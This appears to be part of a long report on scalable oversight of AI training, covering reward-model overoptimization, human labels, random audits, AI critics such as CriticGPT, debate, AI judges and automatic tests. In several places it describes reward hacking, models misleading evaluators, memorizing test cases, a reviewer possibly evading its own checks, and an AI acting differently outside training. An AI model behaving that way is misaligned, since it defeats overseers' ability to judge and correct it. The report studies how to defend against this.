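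The experiment also leaves out human error. The gold model's judgements counted as correct by definition, so the results measure only how much goes wrong when one model imperfectly copies another's judgement. If evaluators can be misled, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, even a perfect copy of their judgement will reward the mistakes that mislead them.

### Fresh labels

Evaluators can correct a reward model by judging new outputs, which show where its scores have gone wrong. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries, people preferred the resulting model by about 65% to 35% over one trained on the same number of labels collected in advance.

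If developers split training into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score will rise by:

βd ln k

Each doubling of the number of rounds helps by the same amount, so going from 8 rounds to 16 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2. The calculation relies on the untested assumption that α and β stay the same in every round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but with diminishing returns.

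Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on preferences. A better reward and a larger model help, but in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best combination tested still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

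### How much more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of extra labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating post-training as a choice among outputs whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the average improvement over the original model can be at most:

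σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)})

K is now the furthest developers let the model move, and q is the share of all possible outputs that would suit a given prompt. The smaller term in the brackets sets the limit. If that is the label term, the limit grows extremely slowly, with the square root of a logarithm. Even with q at 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

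Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that same range, using labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of the logarithm of M fitted the results closely, and much better than M or the square root of M. But for the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The pattern held when they added enough random noise to change a third of the labels.

The theory suggests that developers let K grow in line with ln(qM). With best-of-n, doubling the number of labels justifies choosing from roughly twice as many answers. A modest set of labels can therefore support a large improvement, but each further improvement requires far more labels than the one before. Aouad and colleagues have not tested this with human preferences. More labels also wouldn't correct a mistake that most evaluators share.

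*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by the writer gwern, shows that a small labeling project can fall short. Between November 2019 and January 2020, gwern collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds and used them to train GPT-2 to write better music and poetry. The music seemed to become less repetitive, but in a blind test the trained model's samples won only 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. The difference from half could be chance, but the result shows no large improvement.

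The reward model performed poorly and was easy to fool. gwern suspected that there were too few ratings, since some of Ziegler and colleagues' tasks had needed up to 60,000, but also considered poor settings as a possible cause. There were well over 2,000 ratings, the number at which Gao and colleagues' reward models began to beat chance, but a reward model can beat chance and still be too weak to train against.

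A rule in the borrowed code gave every piece of music a score of −1 because none contained a full stop. The rule made sense for English prose, but gwern had to remove it before training could work.

### Labels on single steps

Developers can also learn more from each output by having evaluators label its steps. A label on a whole solution shows that something is wrong but not where. Lightman and colleagues had evaluators mark the first mistake. Their reward model scored a new solution by estimating the probability that each step was correct and multiplying those probabilities, so ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%.

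Collecting the labels took a lot of work. The team gathered almost 1.09 million and had 800,000 left for training after removing quality checks and unfinished work. Applicants had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and the team removed evaluators whose quality later fell too far. The paper gives no total cost, but assuming 30 seconds per label, all 1.09 million would take about 9,000 hours.

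Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, labeling each step up to the first mistake takes about as much work as judging the whole solution, since an evaluator has to find a mistake to know that the solution is wrong. For most school and competition mathematics, however, a program can check the final answer with almost no effort, so labeling the steps is extra work.

Training on step labels helped the reward model pick correct solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on step labels picked a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. The two models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which only the type of label differed, with the large reward model supplying the labels. Step labels again gave better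 results. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference on easier problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the earlier study having fewer step labels.

Later projects have mostly automated this labeling. One method has a model continue the solution from a given step many times, and labels the step good if enough attempts succeed. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) checked 450 of these labels and corrected 46, about 10%. Other projects translate steps into a formal language that a program can check. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) did this with the logic tools Z3 and Isabelle, and *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label steps for a reward model that reads proofs in ordinary language.

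In these projects, people audit a sample of the labels instead of writing them all. But high overall agreement can hide poor agreement on one type of label. In *PRO-Step*, the researchers agreed with 84% of a model's labels. When they compared those labels with a stronger model's, agreement was 0.82 for final answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether an intermediate step adds anything useful is partly a matter of opinion. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that any model trained to judge steps can be gamed, just like one trained to judge answers.

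### Random audits

Developers can train an AI only on outputs that people have evaluated, which avoids relying on a copy of human judgement. In a 2022 discussion published by the AI company Conjecture, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano outlined a simplified version for an AI that makes plans. Developers take a random sample of the AI's decisions, evaluate them with help from other AIs, and use the results as rewards. Training should favour an AI that tries to act well if every action that the AI knows people would dislike on reflection predictably gets a low reward.

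If people evaluate a random sample of the AI's decisions, the average training update points in the same direction as if they had evaluated every decision, although individual updates are noisier. And if the AI can't tell which decisions people will evaluate, it can't behave badly only on the others.

People are too slow to reward every output directly. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is why Christiano and colleagues turned to reward models in 2017. Having people judge a random sample of outputs is more practical as a check on a reward model. If they regularly judge new outputs, developers can see when human approval stops rising along with the reward model's score, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

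Evaluators can estimate how often common errors occur from a small random sample, however much the model writes. If 10% of outputs are bad and evaluators recognize every bad one, reviewing 1,000 at random will usually give an estimate within two percentage points of the true rate, whether the model wrote 100,000 outputs or 100 million.

A small random sample of human labels can't stand in for reading everything when failures are rare and severe. Suppose one output in a million would cause a disaster. A random sample of 10,000 outputs has only a 1% chance of including one. If reviewers find none, they can conclude only that such failures are probably rarer than about one in 3,300, by the rule of three. Suppose also that 1% of outputs contain an ordinary error, and that each disaster does as much harm as 100,000 of these errors. Disasters would then do ten times as much total harm as ordinary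 errors, but the sample would contain about 100 ordinary errors and almost certainly no disasters, because random sampling selects outputs regardless of how harmful they are.

Christiano named two main ways his scheme could fail. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the AI might behave well in training but pursue other goals in situations that training never covered. A larger random sample of training decisions wouldn't reveal the second problem, because the bad decisions would happen outside training. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture doubted that evaluators' AI assistants could learn to judge complex, dangerous plans without similar examples to train on. Christiano asked why the planning AI could generalize to such plans if its supervisors, learning from the same data, could not.

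### Choosing what people read

Developers can find rare failures faster by choosing outputs that are more likely to contain them. Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2017 by training several reward models and asking people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Differences between predictions are only a rough guide to where reward models are wrong, and models trained on the same labels may make the same mistake with high confidence.

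Lightman and colleagues had a better way to choose which solutions to label. They concentrated on those that the reward model rated highly but that reached wrong answers, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful, though they measured this with a model as the labeler. The advantage seemed to shrink in their largest test, perhaps because the chosen solutions were less varied, and updating the model that chose them brought no further gain. The method also depends on knowing the right answer, which evaluators lack on many of the tasks where they need most help.

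To catch severe failures, developers can select outputs for review where an error could do serious harm, such as answers about medicine doses or commands that delete data. Suppose a model writes a million outputs, 100 of which contain a dangerous error, and evaluators can review 10,000. An automatic filter flags 10,000 outputs as high-stakes, including 80 of the 100 dangerous ones. The last column assumes that about 10% of outputs contain ordinary errors.

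| Outputs reviewed | Dangerous errors that evaluators see | Margin of error for the ordinary error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 1 | ±0.6 points |
| 5,000 flagged, 5,000 random from the rest | 40 | ±0.8 points, for unflagged outputs |
| 10,000 flagged | 80 | No estimate for unflagged outputs |

Splitting the reviews catches 40 times as many dangerous errors and makes the general estimate only slightly less precise. Dangerous errors are also 80 times as common among the flagged outputs as overall, which may help evaluators stay alert to them.

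Targeting distorts the data. Only about 14% of the solutions in Lightman and colleagues' dataset ended in a correct answer, so the dataset was unsuitable for training a reward model on final answers alone. To estimate the overall error rate in the example, developers would have to weight each reviewed output by the number of outputs it represents, which is 2 in the flagged group and 198 in the rest.

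Reviewing only flagged outputs would find the most dangerous errors in this example, but evaluators would never see the 20 that the filter missed. A random review could find one of those 20 even if the filter's designers had not thought of that kind of error, but 5,000 random reviews would have only about a 10% chance of finding one.

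## Can AI critics and automatic checks let evaluators keep up?

Evaluators could catch more bad outputs if an AI critic pointed out possible flaws, or if two AI systems argued over an answer in front of them. An AI judge can also evaluate the output in place of a human. For some tasks, a test suite or proof checker can show whether an output is correct without anyone reading it.

### AI-written critiques

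Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to list every flaw they could find in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from a language model and could adopt any they agreed with. Those who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time, although most of the extra flaws were minor.

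People may also adopt critiques that are wrong. To check for this, the team had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. These writers then judged whether evaluators had found the flaw and whether the evaluators' other complaints were valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
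| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid complaints per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critiques led evaluators to make about two additional valid complaints for every additional invalid one. That is a good ratio, but more than half of evaluators still missed the deliberate flaw.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but the models' ability to criticize their own work improved faster. This suggests that critics could keep pace with the models they check. However, the trend was less consistent on artificial tasks with known answers, and they saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. They also found signs that models could recognize some flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong, which leaves evaluators with no description of the flaw to check.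 This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). It paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they had inserted the bug themselves, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic.

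CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular software libraries. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

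CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques produced more complete reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT produced on its own. They improved the critiques mostly by deleting bad comments, and less often by adding new ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that invented bugs sometimes led people to label outputs wrongly.

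In another test, the team ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

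CriticGPT chose which answers people reviewed as well as writing the critiques, so those answers probably contained more errors to begin with. The comparison therefore doesn't show that critiques make people four times as good at spotting errors. Still, 100 reviews found about 24 serious problems instead of six, which helps a developer with limited reviewing time. Some of the 24 may have been false alarms that the reviewer believed.

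The critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard programming-competition problems. Contractors saw one program that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to identify the correct one without running either. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct program for each problem, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the fault. McAleese and colleagues suspect this imbalance in computing power explains the result, but did not test whether giving the critic more would help.

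They also did not train a model on labels from people who had used the critic. Better reviews should lead to a better model, but they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases, which would not average out in training as random mistakes can.

### Reviewing code in everyday use

By October 2025, a successor to CriticGPT was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the reviewer can read a project's entire code and run programs, whereas earlier systems were often given only the changed lines. In their tests, this access helped a model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

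They chose to let the reviewer miss slightly more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this expression is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking an AI critic's comment takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 5, and fixing a real bug early saves 60. The comment is then worth checking if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right. If fixing the bug early would save 1,000 minutes, a 1.5% chance is enough. A developer who uses critics to filter training data could likewise accept more false alarms about dangerous errors than about untidy code.

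The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Authors change their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. A change suggests that the author found the comment useful, but the figures don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

In one of the team's experiments, the reviewer missed more of the known bugs when it had less computing power, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. This raises some concern because Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share some blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but they have no clean way to measure it. They judge that the reviewer has so far remained about equally effective on both kinds of code.

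### Why false alarms matter more as models improve

A critic saves evaluators time if they read only the outputs it flags, but the saving depends increasingly on how often it flags good outputs by mistake. Suppose a critic flags 60% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. The table shows how many of every 10,000 outputs people would have to read.

| Error rate | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Total to read | Outputs read per bad one |
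|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 1,050 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 555 | 9 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 506 | 84 |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, people have about half as much to read. A further fall to 0.1% hardly changes the amount, because nearly everything they read is a false alarm. Reducing the work further requires a critic that is less likely to flag good outputs. People also never see the 40% of bad outputs that the critic misses.

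### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, a second critic could review it. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose repeating this step as often as necessary. They hypothesize that checking a critique is easier than writing one, just as checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, a critique of a long proof may point the reader to the one step that matters.

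In one method, two people or models answer a question. A critic compares the answers and gives its own answer with reasons. A second-level critic then compares two of these critiques, and a third-level critic compares two second-level critiques. Each critic sees all the earlier work.

In the first test, which involved only people, 32 graduates worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics, average accuracy rose from 66% for people answering directly to 83% for critics, 91% for second-level critics and 94% for third-level critics.

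Much of this improvement came from having more people work on each question. A third-level critique requires seven pieces of work, and a majority vote among seven direct answers was right 86% of the time. The critiques therefore added about eight points more than the vote, or five questions out of 64. On civil-service exam questions, second-level critics scored 86%, compared with 84% for a vote that took the same effort.

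The team next had people judge the work of two AI models on mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the people did. The AI also wrote the lower-level critiques.

| Task and model | People alone | People shown AI answers | Also shown critiques | Also shown critiques of critiques | AI's best score at any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 51% |
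| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% | 64% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% | 65% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% | 68% |

People judging an AI's work usually did better than that AI, even though they did worse than it when answering alone. This is encouraging because, in the studies Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, adding a person to a stronger AI tended to make the results worse.

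There is much less evidence that the extra levels helped. Across the four rows, seeing the AI's answers helped people get 59 more questions right. Adding critiques raised the total by another six, and adding critiques of critiques reduced it by one. Accuracy, where one question is worth about 1.6 points, fell at the last step in three of the four rows. The results support showing people some AI reasoning, but they don't support the claim that each further level makes judging easier.

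The models gained little from critiquing their own work, likely because they rarely found the right answer when neither answer under review was correct. When Qwen2.5-14B, as a critic, compared a right answer with a wrong one, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both were wrong, it gave the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and third-level critiques did no better (1.3%). A person at the end of such a chain could reject both answers, but would probably have to find the right one without help from the critiques.

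### Debate and the lone adviser

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

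The team also tested a lone adviser, a model that argued for one answer, right or wrong. More persuasive advisers made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. A more persuasive adviser can better defend a wrong answer, with no opponent to rebut it. In a debate, the opponent becomes more persuasive too, and the side defending the correct answer usually has better evidence.

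Ordinary RLHF is more like the lone-adviser setup than the debate, because nobody argues against the model's answer. Even when evaluators compare two answers, both usually come from the same model, and neither is written to expose the other's mistakes.

The questions about stories suited debate because a quotation from the text could settle many disputes. Wen, Lou and colleagues cite a study by Kenton and colleagues that found limited benefits from debate on a wider range of reasoning tasks. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants answering questions on subjects such as law and medicine did not do reliably better after reading an argument for each side. A second debater who makes the decisive point may not help a judge who can't understand it.

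Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they treat it as a game between an overseer and a more capable system and rate both with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. The expected chance that the weaker player wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player rated 400 Elo points below its opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. But the same gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game, because some games reward extra ability more than others. Researchers estimated this relationship for four games played by language models, then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do if each supervised a slightly stronger system. When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of success was about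 52% in debate and 9–14% in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in code.

These figures come from AI systems playing simplified games, so they don't predict how well human evaluators would do. But they suggest that the choice of method matters a great deal, and that even the best of these methods would fail too often to prevent a rare disaster by itself.

### AI judges and shared blind spots

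An AI judge isn't limited by how much a person can read, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it judges. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about code and mathematics. For example, they deleted the part of a database command that limited it to inactive accounts, so that the command would erase every user.

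A model then revised each answer twice, once without help and once with simulated user feedback explaining how to fix the error. The researchers were most interested in cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error. A reliable judge should always prefer that revision.

In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged such pairs of revisions by a smaller model. It chose the correct revision 87.7% of the time on prompts where it could fix the planted error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time on prompts where it had needed feedback. An AI judge therefore seems least reliable on the errors that a similar model can't correct for itself, which are the ones where developers most need an outside check.

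The judge was also more accurate when it had a larger advantage over the model it was judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than both, chose the correct revision in 81% of the smaller model's pairs but only 55% of Gemini 3 Flash's. In the remaining cases, it chose the revision that still contained the error or called a tie. A developer has no stronger model to judge its best one, so it can have this advantage only when judging its weaker models.

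Gemini 3.1 Pro could detect the planted errors when the answers were otherwise almost identical, preferring the original to the corrupted version at least 96% of the time. The revisions also differed in tone, length and layout, and the model seems to have given these differences too much weight, much as people do.

The study used an AI system to judge which revisions had fixed the error. On the planted errors, its agreement with human annotators was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On feedback from real conversations, agreement was only 0.24, so the results there are much less certain. The team did not ask people to judge the pairs of revisions, because a small trial showed that the answers were too long and varied for this. It is therefore unknown whether human evaluators would have done better than the AI judge.

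The results do show that even a little outside information can help. On a subset of the prompts, the smaller model fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, about 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix them. An evaluator who can recognize a bad answer but can't correct it may still help a model improve.

### Rewards from automatic checks

A program can judge some outputs independently of the model's beliefs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek used to train R1, relies on such programs. An attempt that passes the check usually earns a reward of 1, and one that fails earns 0.

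When tests check the outputs, human work grows with the number of problems instead of the number of outputs. If someone spends an hour writing tests for a problem and the model attempts it 1,000 times during training, that comes to 3.6 seconds of human work per attempt. Fatigue doesn't affect the tests, and they work just as well when errors are rare.

A test checks only what its author thought to include. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and tests it on three lists. A program that has memorized the three correct results will pass. A person reading the code would notice immediately, but this kind of training doesn't require anyone to read it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment on misleading evaluators showed a subtler version of this failure. Training on two simple tests per problem produced faulty programs that were harder for people to catch.

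Tests can also reject correct outputs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The share in the whole collection is probably lower, since the audit focused on problems with many failures. But those 82 problems alone make up about 16% of the collection, even though software developers had already screened it for unfair tests.

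Flawed tests like these matter more as models improve. Suppose the tests for 50 out of 1,000 problems reject every correct solution, and the model is equally likely to solve each problem.

| Problems the model really solves | Solutions that fail the tests | Failures that are really correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 5% |
| 95% | 98 | 49% |
| 99% | 60 | 83% |

A developer can reasonably treat a failed test as a sign of a bad program when the model is weak, but most of a very good model's failures come from faulty tests. In training, a correct solution to one of these 50 problems never earns a reward, and the model may instead learn to guess whatever unstated detail the test requires. People therefore have to recheck the tests as the model improves, and its failures show them where to start. Tests that are too easy are harder to find, because the bad programs that pass them look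 like successes.

Training and human review also need different kinds of checks. Trębacz and colleagues want training checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms, and these checks can use information about the task that a reviewer wouldn't normally have. A reviewer whose output developers see has to be right more often. The team warns that a model trained too hard against an over-sensitive check could become too cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users.

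### What a formal proof settles

Formal proofs, such as those written in Lean, come closest to removing the need for human judgement. A small, well-tested program checks each proof and rejects invalid arguments, however clever they are. A 1,000-page proof that passes is as trustworthy as a one-page proof that does.

The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as somebody formalized it. Suppose a model is asked to prove that a rule holds for all prime numbers, but the formal version covers only even primes greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so the formal statement is true whatever the rule is, and the checker will accept a proof of it. Experts would easily notice this mistake, but a similar one could be buried in a long chain of definitions. The formal version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, which shows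 why people have to compare the two.

A reader who trusts the checker still saves a lot of work, because they can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. A more capable model may find longer and stranger proofs, but the reader's job gets no harder as long as the statement stays understandable. If the result depends on new concepts the model has defined, the reader has to understand those too.

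Much of what people ask models to do can't be formalized this way. A proof can show that a program always returns a sorted list, for example, but not that the user needed the list sorted.

### What is left for people to judge

Each method leaves people a different job, and the size of that job depends on the task.

| Task | Most useful help | What people still have to judge | What happens as the model improves |
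|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | Critiques and debates that quote the text | Whether the quotation supports the answer | Checking stays manageable unless the answer depends on interpretation |
| Programs with a clear purpose | Tests, and critics that can run code | Whether the tests cover what matters | People read less code but have to examine the tests more closely |
| Formal mathematics | Proof checkers | Whether the formal statement means what it should | Effort depends on the statement and its definitions, not on the proof |
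| Specialist questions without a source to check | Critiques and debates | Which technical claims to believe | The difficulty moves from the answer to the arguments about it |
| Advice, writing and open-ended research | Critiques that suggest what to look for | Most of what makes the output good | People save little effort unless they trust an AI judge |

Automatic checks reduce human effort most reliably, because people can decide what counts as correct before the model produces anything. Critiques and debates help with a wider range of tasks, but people have to judge new arguments each time, and a better model may produce arguments that are harder to follow. AI judges reduce human effort the most, but relying on them assumes that they can detect errors the model can't.

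Automatic checks also save less time outside training. Tests that take an hour to write can check 1,000 attempts at the same problem during training, but an hour of test writing may check only one output when a customer asks an agent for a new piece of software. If a model writes the tests too, somebody still has to decide whether they test the right things.
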